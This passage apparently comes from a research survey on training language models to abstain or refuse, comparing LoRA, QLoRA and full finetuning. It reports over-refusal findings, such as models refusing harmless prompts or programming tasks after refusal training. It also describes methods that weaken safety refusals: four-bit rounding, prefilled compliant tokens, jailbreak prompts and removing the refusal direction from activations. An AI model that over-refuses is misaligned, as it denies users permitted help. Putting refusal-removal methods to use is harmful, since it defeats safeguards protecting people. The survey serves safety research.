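*Second Guess* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested newer models and supports the idea that training on answers can remove abstention from one model and leave another almost unaffected. It trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer multiple-choice questions, with no training to abstain. Each model had a separate adapter for each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA, QASC, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Each training set had 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

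The study is named after its method, which works outside the model. A program runs each question through the model twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time, and counts any change of answer as an abstention. The table sums the published counts for the four datasets, with 100 test questions from each.

| | Qwen3-4B: before training | After | Llama-3.1-8B: before training | After |
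|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original question | 260 of 400 | 277 of 400 | 245 of 400 | 268 of 400 |
| Chose "I don't know" when offered | 4 of 400 | 8 of 400 | 1 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Wrong answers that changed | 69 of 140 | 53 of 123 | 68 of 155 | 63 of 132 |
| Correct answers that changed | 30 of 260 | 32 of 277 | 30 of 245 | 20 of 268 |

Neither model used the "I don't know" option to any extent, before or after training, which is the opposite of what happened with the "Unknown" option. This may be because "unknown" can describe the question, while "I don't know" describes the model.

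Whether a model changed its answer was much more informative. Separation here is the share of wrong answers that changed minus the share of correct answers that changed. After the models were trained to answer, it fell from about 38 to 32 points in Qwen and rose from about 32 to 40 points in Llama. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so these opposite movements may be noise, and the training did not clearly damage the signal in either model.

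The result was different when Aravindan and Kejriwal showed a model its own answer and asked whether it was correct, counting a rejected answer as an abstention. Their published precision and error rates imply that Llama rejected 129 of its 400 answers before training and only 2 after it. Its rejections before training were somewhat selective, covering 43% of its wrong answers and 26% of its correct ones. Qwen rarely rejected its answers even before the same training, with 9 rejections out of 300 before and 13 after on the three datasets other than SuperGPQA. An adapter that has learned to reply with an option letter may also handle a request for a verdict badly, which would again be an effect of format.

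Aravindan and Kejriwal report that self-checking still lowered the finetuned models' error rate by 7.9 percentage points on average, but nearly all of that comes from Qwen on SuperGPQA, where the error rate fell from 58% to zero. A model that rejected almost everything would produce the same figure. In the other seven combinations of model and benchmark, the average reduction was less than one point.

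*Second Guess* also reports that asking twice helped weaker models more. Its measure, composite risk, is the share of questions that end in a wrong answer or in the loss of a correct one. The improvement was smaller by 0.47 percentage points for each extra point of accuracy. But this doesn't require weaker models to be better at noticing their mistakes. If a model has accuracy p, and the method catches a share w of its wrong answers and withholds a share v of its correct ones, the improvement is

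w(1 − p) − vp,

which falls by w + v for each unit of p. Across the four untrained models in the study, w was 50% and v was 16%. If every model had exactly these rates, the improvement would shrink by 0.66 points for each point of accuracy, more than the observed 0.47. A weaker model can gain more simply because it has more errors to catch, which is a reason for caution about any claim that weaker models benefit most from abstention.

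The base model can also affect which method works best. TAPS, which leaves abstention to an outside program, beat TruthRL on average only because of its results on Qwen3-8B.

Refusal training may depend less on the base model than abstention training does, since the right response to a harmful request is the same for every model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) supports this, reporting that LoRA refusal training consistently improved safety across model architectures. But models start with different amounts of refusal training, so adapter data that works well for one could make another refuse too much.

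### What four-bit rounding does before any training

QLoRA could affect refusal and abstention in two ways. Quantising the weights may change how often the base model declines to answer, and the adapter may then learn something different because it trains on the quantised model. The evidence on quantisation alone is much better than the evidence on training a quantised model.

Abbas and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, without finetuning them, at 16 bits and in NF4, the format that QLoRA uses. Each model received the same 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 250 safe prompts from XSTest. In the table, asterisks mark statistically significant changes in refusal, and the last column gives figures only for those changes.

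| Model | Change in refusal of harmful prompts | Harmful prompts with a changed outcome | Change in refusal of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −4.0 points* | 4.4% | not significant |
| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8 points* | 11.0% | −7.2 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −18.5 points* | 28.1% | not significant |
| Gemma-3-1B | −6.2 points* | 17.7% | not significant |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +1.2 points | 2.7% | not significant |
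| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 points | 0.8% | +5.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 points | 5.2% | +22.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 points | 0.8% | −15.2 points |

On average, refusal of harmful prompts fell by 4.7 percentage points, but the three SmolLM2 models account for 86% of that fall. Average refusal of safe prompts rose by only half a point, but this average is even less informative because one model's rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2. The two Qwen2.5 models refused nearly as many harmful prompts as before, but the smaller one refused many more safe prompts and the larger one far fewer. Quantisation can therefore make a model more or less selective, even within one family.

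Part of the measured change comes from the program that detects refusals. Suppose the true refusal rate is π, the detector finds a share s of refusals, and it correctly passes over a share c of other replies. With f for the 16-bit model and q for the quantised one, Abbas and colleagues show that the measured change is

(s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q).

If the detector has the same error rates on both models, s and c don't change and only the term with π_q − π_f remains. A detector that is better than chance can then understate the true change but not reverse it. If its error rates differ between the models, the measured refusal rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. For example, if both models refuse 60% of prompts and the detector has no false positives but finds 80% of the first model's refusals and 70% of the second's, measured refusal falls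 from 48% to 42%. Comparisons before and after finetuning have the same problem.

To correct for this, Abbas and colleagues adjusted the automatic counts using two people's labels for 100 replies. After the adjustment, refusal fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The correction assumes that the detector's errors follow the same pattern at both precisions, and the sample was too small to test this well. If the true rate of harmful compliance among replies with the same automatic labels were 2.6 points lower in NF4, the rise would disappear. Labels from a separate classifier, WildGuard, also showed less refusal and more harmful compliance on average, so the direction of the changes is more certain than their size.

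Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three larger models in a different four-bit format, again without finetuning, and found that quantisation did not shift their safety behaviour in a consistent direction. In one test, Kaya started each model's reply to 562 harmful requests with eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Those tokens came from a copy of the same model modified not to refuse. Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time at four bits, against 18.0% at 16 bits. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

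In another test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, and wrote their own replies from the start. Llama-3.2-3B was the model that changed here, complying with 45.0% of the prompts before quantisation and 34.8% in four bits. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless prompts written in the same style, so it had not simply become better at recognising harm. That comparison was exploratory, but it shows why a rise in refusal after quantisation isn't necessarily an improvement.

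Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. The quantised model has weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Kaya built other models by shuffling the entries of E or replacing them with random noise of the same size. On average, these models showed almost no change in compliance. Scaling the real error, from −E through E/2 to 2E, changed compliance almost in proportion. The effects therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, not from a general loss of precision.

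Studies of quantisation disagree partly because different four-bit formats round the same weights differently, so they can change the same model in different ways. Q4_K_M, a format common on personal computers, had no significant effect on compliance in Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar (2026) in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some quantised models, but by no more than 3 in any model using Q4_K_M.

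Ordinary quality checks may miss the change. With half of the rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points, but the probability it gave to ordinary text barely changed. Measuring the refusal direction inside the network is also an unreliable substitute for testing behaviour. The rounding error moved activations along that direction as expected in both models, but it also did so in some quantised models whose behaviour did not change.

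Kaya was the only human annotator in the study, and most of the results rely on a language model as judge. Quantising the three models to eight bits did not significantly change their rate of harmful replies when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. A few examples of a quantised model complying where the original refused are therefore not evidence that it has become less safe.

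There is less evidence about abstention. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, NF4 raised the share of "unknown" answers by 2.6 points in SmolLM2-360M and changed it by less than one point in the other seven models. These figures come from scoring each option separately, and Llama-3.2-1B almost never chose "unknown" in that format. The small changes don't show that quantisation is harmless, because a model that doesn't abstain at 16 bits can't abstain any less at 4 bits.

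### LoRA and QLoRA on the same data

*Using Custom Data to Train and Evaluate Chatbots with Existing AI Tools* (Chhetri, 2026), a master's thesis at Weber State University, compared LoRA with QLoRA directly. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used rank-16 adapters and trained for three epochs on 520 questions and answers about the university's computer science programmes. The QLoRA run stored the base model in NF4 and also used an eight-bit version of the optimiser, so the storage format was not quite the only difference.

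The test had 44 answerable questions and 8 with no answer in the university's documents. "Abstention accuracy" was the share of all 52 questions on which the model correctly chose whether to answer, even if its answer was wrong. The LoRA model chose correctly on 47 questions (90.4%) and the QLoRA model on 46 (88.5%), a difference too small to show that quantisation affects abstention.

The scores are also less impressive than they look, because a model that answered every question would get 44 of the 52 right, or 84.6%. The LoRA model scored 47, so it must have made three more correct abstentions than mistaken ones. The QLoRA model scored 46, so it must have made two more. Chhetri notes that both models rarely abstained, so they probably answered most of the unanswerable questions.

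A third system searched the university's documents and abstained when it found too little evidence. It abstained on all 8 unanswerable questions, but also on 17 of the 44 answerable ones. Its abstention accuracy was therefore the lowest, at 67.3%, although it was far better than the adapters at recognising unanswerable questions. Its separation, the difference between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, was 61 points, compared with 38 for LoRA and 25 for QLoRA if the adapters never abstained on an answerable question. Chhetri recognises that the adapters had higher abstention accuracy mainly because they answered more often.

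QLoRA answered 22 of the 44 answerable questions correctly, against 27 for LoRA, according to an automatic check for the expected facts. But when Chhetri reviewed 30 replies from each model by hand, 40% of QLoRA's contained made-up information, compared with 50% of LoRA's. The thesis reports one training run for each method, and differences of this size could easily arise between two runs of the same method.

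Training a model to abstain can change how often it declines by much more than rounding usually does. The QASPER adapters changed abstention by between 32 and 99 percentage points, while the largest change in refusal from four-bit rounding in the tables of Abbas and colleagues and of Kaya was 22.4 points, on safe prompts. The comparison is rough because the two effects concern different kinds of declining, but it suggests that an adapter can still change how often a model declines when the base model is quantised. A test with 8 unanswerable questions is too small to show whether the adapter learns to decline the right prompts as well as it would at 16 bits.

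Changing a model's quantisation after training can also affect whether it declines. If a QLoRA adapter has learned to compensate for the effect of the rounding error E on declining, attaching it to the original 16-bit weights removes E but leaves the compensation. Rounding the merged model to another four-bit format introduces a different error. Kaya's results suggest that either step could change refusal noticeably in some models and not at all in others, though the experiments included no trained adapters. Developers should therefore test refusal and abstention on the version of the model that people will use.

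## Do adapters preserve general performance better than full finetuning?

Developers often choose LoRA because they expect it to cause less forgetting than full finetuning. The best-known evidence, from 2024, concerns code and mathematics. Later experiments found the same pattern in some settings and the reverse in others. Few researchers have tested the claim on refusal or abstention.

### The 2024 experiments

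Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared full finetuning with LoRA by training Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they tested continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages, and instruction finetuning for up to 16 epochs on problems with worked answers. The instruction datasets had about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They used LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

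The study measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It measured forgetting by averaging the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Random guessing would score about 0.33. Scoring on these tests compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, so a model can't lose marks by declining to answer.

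The target scores in the table are the best each method reached. The general scores come from particular checkpoints that Biderman and colleagues compared, so the scores in a row don't always come from the same model.

| Training | Target score: full finetuning | Target score: LoRA, rank 256 | General score: full finetuning | General score: LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
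| Code, instruction finetuning | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics, instruction finetuning | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

LoRA caused much less forgetting than full finetuning when models were trained on code, but hardly less when they were trained on mathematics. In continued pretraining on mathematics, full finetuning improved mathematical performance far more than LoRA did, and the two methods' general scores were almost the same.

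A model that changes less usually forgets less, so it is more useful to compare how much each method forgets for the same gain on the target task. On this measure, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA was better for instruction finetuning on code, where it matched full finetuning on HumanEval at rank 256 and forgot less. Full finetuning had the better trade-off for instruction finetuning on mathematics. They also trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of conversations and tasks that is closer to the data developers use to shape an assistant's behaviour. On that dataset, LoRA matched full finetuning on chat quality, even at lower ranks, and forgot less after six epochs.

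*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full finetuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so the difference was not just a result of LoRA learning less. But the advantage depended on LoRA's scaling constant α, particularly at high ranks, and according to the paper it is not guaranteed.

Low forgetting can also be a sign of poor learning. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained BERT, a small and much older model, on several classification tasks in turn. Full finetuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on the earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6. Yet the fully finetuned model had the higher average accuracy at the end, at 64.5% against 59.5%, because LoRA had learned less in the first place.

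### Newer models and other adapters

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, compared adapters with full finetuning on two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They finetuned each model on mathematics or medical reasoning, then measured general performance on IFEval (which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions), Natural Questions and BBH (a varied set of reasoning problems). The table shows the change from the original model, in percentage points, after supervised finetuning.

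| Model and subject | Full finetuning: target | Full finetuning: general | LoRA, rank 32: target | LoRA, rank 32: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | +15.3 | −12.7 | +10.1 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | +7.3 | −12.6 | +3.1 | −11.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | +6.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | +2.8 | −30.7 | −2.1 | −26.1 |

LoRA lost less general performance than full finetuning in three of the four cases, but it also gained less on the target subject. For Qwen on mathematics, full finetuning lost 0.83 points of general performance for each point gained on the target, and rank-32 LoRA lost 0.87. LoRA made Llama worse even at the subject it was trained on, and Llama on mathematics was the one case where LoRA lost more general performance than full finetuning.

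In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the training objective made a much larger difference than the choice between LoRA and full finetuning. When they used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO instead of supervised finetuning, general performance changed by −5.0 to +1.7 points with full finetuning and by −4.2 to +1.3 points with rank-8 LoRA. A developer worried about forgetting may therefore gain more by changing the training objective than by switching to an adapter.

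Differences of a few points in these results are unreliable because PEFT-Arena used a shared learning rate for supervised finetuning and trained each configuration once, as Li and colleagues point out. When Qwen was finetuned on mathematics with LoRA, its general performance fell by 5.3 points at rank 4, 12.1 at rank 16 and 8.8 at rank 32. There is no obvious reason why forgetting should be greatest at rank 16.

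Li and colleagues avoided these problems in their own comparison of six PEFT methods. They chose each method's learning rate from five candidates and trained each configuration three times. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, and measured forgetting by the rise in loss on Wikipedia articles. They also adapted an image generator, which accounted for 4 of the 12 settings. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of the 12.

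DoRA, the LoRA variant that learns the magnitude of the weights separately, had higher task scores than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons. But four of those ten were on image tasks, and the other leads were small. DoRA led by 0.2 and 0.07 percentage points in its two mathematics wins, and by at most 1.3 points in code. These leads are little reason to prefer DoRA, which typically forgot slightly more than LoRA.

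The differences in forgetting were often small too. After training on code, LoRA lowered the typical probability that Llama gave to each token of the Wikipedia text by about 1.1%. DoRA lowered it by 1.3% and PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest components of the original weights, by 4.2%. PiSSA caused the most forgetting but also had the highest score on one of the two programming tests. These results don't show whether any of the adapters causes less forgetting than full finetuning, because all six methods are forms of PEFT.

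The best rank may also depend on the task. *How Much is Too Much?* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA at several ranks with full finetuning on question-answering datasets that test reasoning and recall. LoRA was competitive and sometimes better, particularly on reasoning tasks at certain ranks, and the pattern of forgetting varied by task.

### Learning rate, training length and rank

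The learning rates chosen for LoRA and full finetuning can affect which appears to forget less. Biderman and colleagues used the rate that gave the best score on the target task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, instead trained at many rates, tested checkpoints throughout each run, and compared all the combinations of learning and forgetting that each method could reach.

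When they considered only the learning rate that produced the most learning, they reproduced the 2024 result. But when they included all the learning rates, they could find, for any LoRA checkpoint, a fully finetuned one that learned at least as much and forgot less. Lowering the learning rate had made full finetuning learn less and forget less, as LoRA does. This held when full finetuning used the same optimiser as pretraining (AdamW for Llama 2). Other optimisers gave a worse trade-off between learning and forgetting.

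This seriously challenges the claim that low rank itself protects a model, but it doesn't settle the question. The Llama-2-7B experiment used MetaMathQA, a mathematics dataset on which Biderman and colleagues had already found that full finetuning had the better trade-off. Liu and colleagues tested the code dataset, where LoRA had looked better in 2024, on GPT-2-small, a far smaller model. Full finetuning might not have the same advantage on code in a larger model.

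Their theory helps to explain why the learning rate matters so much. Let θ be the weights after pretraining, Δ the change that finetuning makes, and L the loss on the pretraining data. If Δ is small, then

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient of L and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Pretraining ends near a minimum, so g is close to zero and the increase in loss is roughly ½ΔᵀHΔ. Halving Δ therefore cuts forgetting to about a quarter. The gradient for the new task is not close to zero, so to a first approximation, halving Δ only halves what the model learns. A smaller change is then a better bargain, whether it comes from an adapter or from full finetuning.

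Experiments at least partly support this. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, a lower learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general performance while keeping target performance comparable, though it didn't always eliminate the loss. Huang and colleagues found that a model with weights partway between the original and finetuned ones often had a better trade-off than either. With LoRA, a developer can make such a model after training by reducing α.

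A change to the weights raises the loss more in directions where the loss curves sharply than in directions where it is flat, so the formula depends on the direction of Δ but not on its rank. Li and colleagues found some evidence that direction matters. They split the weight matrices into components ordered by their size before training, then undid the change to one group of components at a time. Undoing the change to the largest components reduced forgetting most, on average, for all six methods. It also lowered LoRA's mathematics accuracy by 27 percentage points on Llama, but by only one point on Qwen. The changes that cause forgetting can therefore be the same ones that improve performance on the new task.

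LoRA's low rank doesn't by itself prevent changes that harm the model's earlier abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still caused forgetting, and that penalising changes according to their estimated effect on earlier abilities improved performance on those abilities by about four percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further, but the model learned more slowly or learned less.

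A poor learning rate can also reverse LoRA's usual ranking. When Li and colleagues compared six methods, LoRA caused the most forgetting in one mathematics setting, which used the smallest adapter on Qwen. They had selected the learning rate for the best target accuracy, which led to a high rate for LoRA in this setting. LoRA caused less forgetting at larger adapter sizes.

Training length can also make the comparison unfair. In the 2024 mathematics experiment, full finetuning reached 0.641 on GSM8K after two epochs, while rank-256 LoRA needed eight epochs to reach its best score of 0.634. Forgetting tended to grow with training, so comparing the methods after the same number of epochs can count forgetting from epochs that full finetuning didn't need. It would be fairer to stop each run when it reaches the same target score.

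Biderman and colleagues found that higher-rank adapters generally learned more and forgot more, while Liu and colleagues found that they usually gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. These results are compatible, because a higher-rank adapter trained at a lower learning rate can forget less than a low-rank adapter trained at a higher one. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) therefore varied LoRA's rank, α and choice of adapted matrices when comparing it with full finetuning at different learning rates.

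A higher rank doesn't always improve learning. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained models to carry out multi-step procedures in conversation, and full finetuning beat LoRA at every rank tested. In the travel domain, LoRA's average task-success score from a second judge fell from 3.69 at the lowest rank to 3.10 at the highest. The paper attributes LoRA's overall deficit to its limited rank, because the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 42.5% of the change that full finetuning made to a three-billion-parameter model. That doesn't explain why higher ranks did worse. It also doesn't prove that the task needs a high-rank change, because full finetuning may find a high-rank solution even when a low-rank one exists, as Biderman and colleagues note about their own measurements.

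### Evidence from training models to decline

The most direct support for using LoRA comes from Brahman and colleagues (2024), who found, according to the survey by Wen and colleagues, that full finetuning on examples of declining led to over-refusal and forgetting, and that LoRA reduced both. LoRA's low rank may not explain the improvement, because too high a learning rate in full finetuning could cause the same problems. If so, lowering the rate might help as much as switching to LoRA.

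Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, controlled the comparison much more carefully, but for a different kind of model, classifiers that label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. Their two models, both from the Ettin family, have about 400 million parameters each and were pretrained on the same data. One is an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other is a decoder, which reads from left to right and can generate text. They trained each on 29,095 prompts, with either full finetuning or rank-16 LoRA on all the linear layers of attention and the MLP, and usually repeated each run 15 times.

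With learning rates taken from earlier research, full finetuning was 2.1 to 2.8 percentage points more accurate than LoRA when the models learned only the label. Alderete and colleagues then ran the same learning-rate search for both methods on the encoder. A quarter of the original rate was best for each, raising LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points but full finetuning's by only 0.2. At the new rates, LoRA scored 84.4% on the test and full finetuning 84.1%, a difference within the two-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

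LoRA also caught up with full finetuning on the decoder when Alderete and colleagues trained the model to write "safe" or "unsafe" and then a one-sentence reason. LoRA's accuracy rose by 4.0 points to 82.7%, compared with 82.6% for full finetuning. The reason came after the label, so it couldn't influence the decision at test time and must have helped by changing what the model learned in training.

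The table shows how these classifiers did on OR-Bench, the larger of the two over-refusal tests described earlier. A classifier should flag few of the test's harmless prompts and most of its harmful ones. All figures come from runs at the original learning rates.

| Classifier | Harmless prompts flagged: LoRA | Full finetuning | Harmful prompts flagged: LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
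| Decoder, label from an added output layer | 61.7% | 53.3% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Decoder, written label | 66.0% | 45.7% | 81.8% | 73.9% |
| Decoder, written label and reason | 29.1% | 34.2% | 88.4% | 93.0% |
| Encoder, label from an added output layer | 37.9% | 27.1% | 89.0% | 92.7% |

LoRA flagged more harmless prompts than full finetuning in three of the four comparisons, the opposite of what Brahman and colleagues reported. This is only weak evidence that LoRA makes over-refusal worse, because its learning rate was too high on the encoder and may have been too high on the decoder. Repeated runs of the same configuration also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 13 to 18 points.

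Adding the reason had a clearer effect. With LoRA, the share of harmless prompts flagged fell by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 24 to 50), and the share of harmful prompts flagged rose. The gap between the two shares, the same separation measure used earlier for abstention, grew from 16 to 59 points. With full finetuning, the gap grew from 28 to 59 points, so the two methods were then about equally selective.

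To find out why the reason helped, Alderete and colleagues replaced it with other text and retrained the LoRA decoder. A fixed sentence of similar length didn't improve accuracy. Reasons taken from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and reasons taken regardless of label kept 42%. Some of the benefit therefore came from matching the reason to its prompt. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because halving the learning rate raised the label-only version's accuracy by 1.7 points, and they didn't retrain the version with reasons at that rate.

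Even the best of these classifiers flagged over a quarter of the harmless prompts. Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general model about twenty times larger, was prompted for a label and flagged 2.6% of the harmless prompts and 94.7% of the harmful ones. It was less accurate than the trained classifiers on prompts like those in their training data, so a test using only such prompts would not have shown that the classifiers flag too many harmless prompts.

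The experiment provides no evidence about forgetting, because a classifier only labels prompts for another system to act on and doesn't have to write refusals or keep answering ordinary questions well. It does suggest that, for learning to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the learning rate and the content of the training examples matter more than whether finetuning uses LoRA or updates all the weights.

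### How far results from mathematics and code apply to abstention

Abstention training mostly teaches a model when to use a reply it could already produce, while training on code or mathematics teaches it to solve problems it previously got wrong. LoRA's main weakness in the 2024 experiments was that it learned less at low ranks, which may therefore matter less for abstention. But its advantage of forgetting less may also be smaller, since a fully finetuned model might need only a small change to learn the same behaviour.

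Abstention datasets are also smaller. The experiments described earlier used about 2,000 to 20,000 examples, while the instruction datasets that Biderman and colleagues used for up to 16 epochs had roughly 100,000 to 400,000. Li and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples of code or mathematics, and most of their LoRA runs only slightly damaged general text prediction. Moon's abstention adapters lost no measurable knowledge, and the few adapters that Wolfe and colleagues tested on other tasks mostly kept their performance. None of these experiments compared adapters with full finetuning.

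Finetuning on a small dataset can still cause substantial forgetting, as it did when Zhu and colleagues fully finetuned a model on TriviaQA answers. Abstention training usually consists of factual questions, and factual recall may be easier to damage than the general abilities that most studies of forgetting measure. Zhu and colleagues didn't repeat the run with LoRA, so an adapter might have done equally badly.

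Evidence from mathematics and code is least useful for judging over-abstention. A model could decline half the questions it can answer and still score as well on HellaSwag or predict Wikipedia text as well as before. These scores therefore can't show whether LoRA makes a model better at choosing when to abstain.

For a developer training on a few thousand abstention examples, LoRA at a carefully chosen learning rate is a reasonable first choice because it takes little compute and probably poses little risk to general performance. But the evidence doesn't show that full finetuning would do more damage at an equally well-chosen rate, or that LoRA will prevent over-abstention. If the training data give opposite targets to questions the model can't tell apart, both methods will learn from the same contradiction. The best way to reduce over-abstention with either method may therefore be to change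 the examples.

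## Can a model learn to refuse harmful requests without losing reasoning ability?

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers often make one by finetuning a chat model on worked solutions, but this tends to weaken the refusals the chat model had learned. A second round of finetuning can restore them, but the model may then get worse at mathematics and science. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as this drop in reasoning performance, measured against the reasoning model before refusal training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any loss of general performance caused by safety training.

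### How large the tax can be

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much reasoning ability was lost in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all made from the same Qwen chat model. They fully finetuned each model for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. In SafeChain, the chain of thought is long and discusses the particular request. The table gives results for one model, s1.1-32B, on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column is the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier judged harmful.

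| s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful replies, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points but removed just half of the harmful replies. On the other two models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of one of them, LIMO-32B, by eight points without making it safer.

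These are large losses for 1,000 training examples, but lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the ability to reason. DirectRefusal contains no harmless requests, so nothing in it discourages the model from refusing a mathematics problem or answering without working it out. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a model fully finetuned on this dataset often refused programming tasks. The standard test software had hidden this by starting each reply with a sentence that introduced a program, which more or less forced the model to write one.

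Prompts can also cause a similar loss without any training. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with three prompting methods that make models safer. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 88% to between 75% and 81%. The prompts did not change the model's weights, so at least some of the trade-off comes from how the model uses its abilities.

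### Does refusal depend on only a few directions?

The case for using adapters here begins with research on how models represent refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took a chat model's average activations on harmful instructions and subtracted its average activations on harmless ones. This gives a vector r. If r has length 1, then computing

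x − (x · r)r

removes that direction from an activation x. When they did this at every layer and every token, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests began to comply with them. Adding r to the activations made the same models refuse harmless requests.

A rank-1 adapter could have a similar effect if the one direction it adds to a layer's output points towards refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also cite research that traced safety behaviour to a low-rank part of the weights, which is closer to what an adapter changes.

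Later work has complicated the single-direction account. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found infinite families of directions that can control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal or abstention, including those prompted by hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Yet pushing the activations along any of them raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, as with the refusal and abstention directions described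 earlier. Removing the direction for harmful requests suppressed safety refusals, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests.

So a few directions may be enough to set how often a model refuses, but pushing along one of them does not solve the separate problem of deciding which requests to refuse.

### Rank-1 adapters against full finetuning

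Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether low-rank training avoids the tax. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Distill-Llama-8B and Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by finetuning smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They trained each on DirectRefusal, with full finetuning for five epochs and with LoRA for ten. The LoRA adapters had rank 1 and α = 16 and covered only the MLP layers. The 14B model therefore received 144 separate rank-1 changes, one for each of the three MLP matrices in its 48 layers.

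They tested a copy of the model from every epoch. To measure safety, they had Llama-Guard-3-8B judge the model's replies to the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and to requests from BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. To measure reasoning, they used AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, along with versions of both with stricter tests. The model answered each question eight times, and its score was the average share of correct answers.

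The paper defines the safety score as the share of replies judged harmful, but in its plots a higher score means a safer model, and the untrained reasoning models score low. Presumably the definition is a mistake and the score is the share of replies judged safe.

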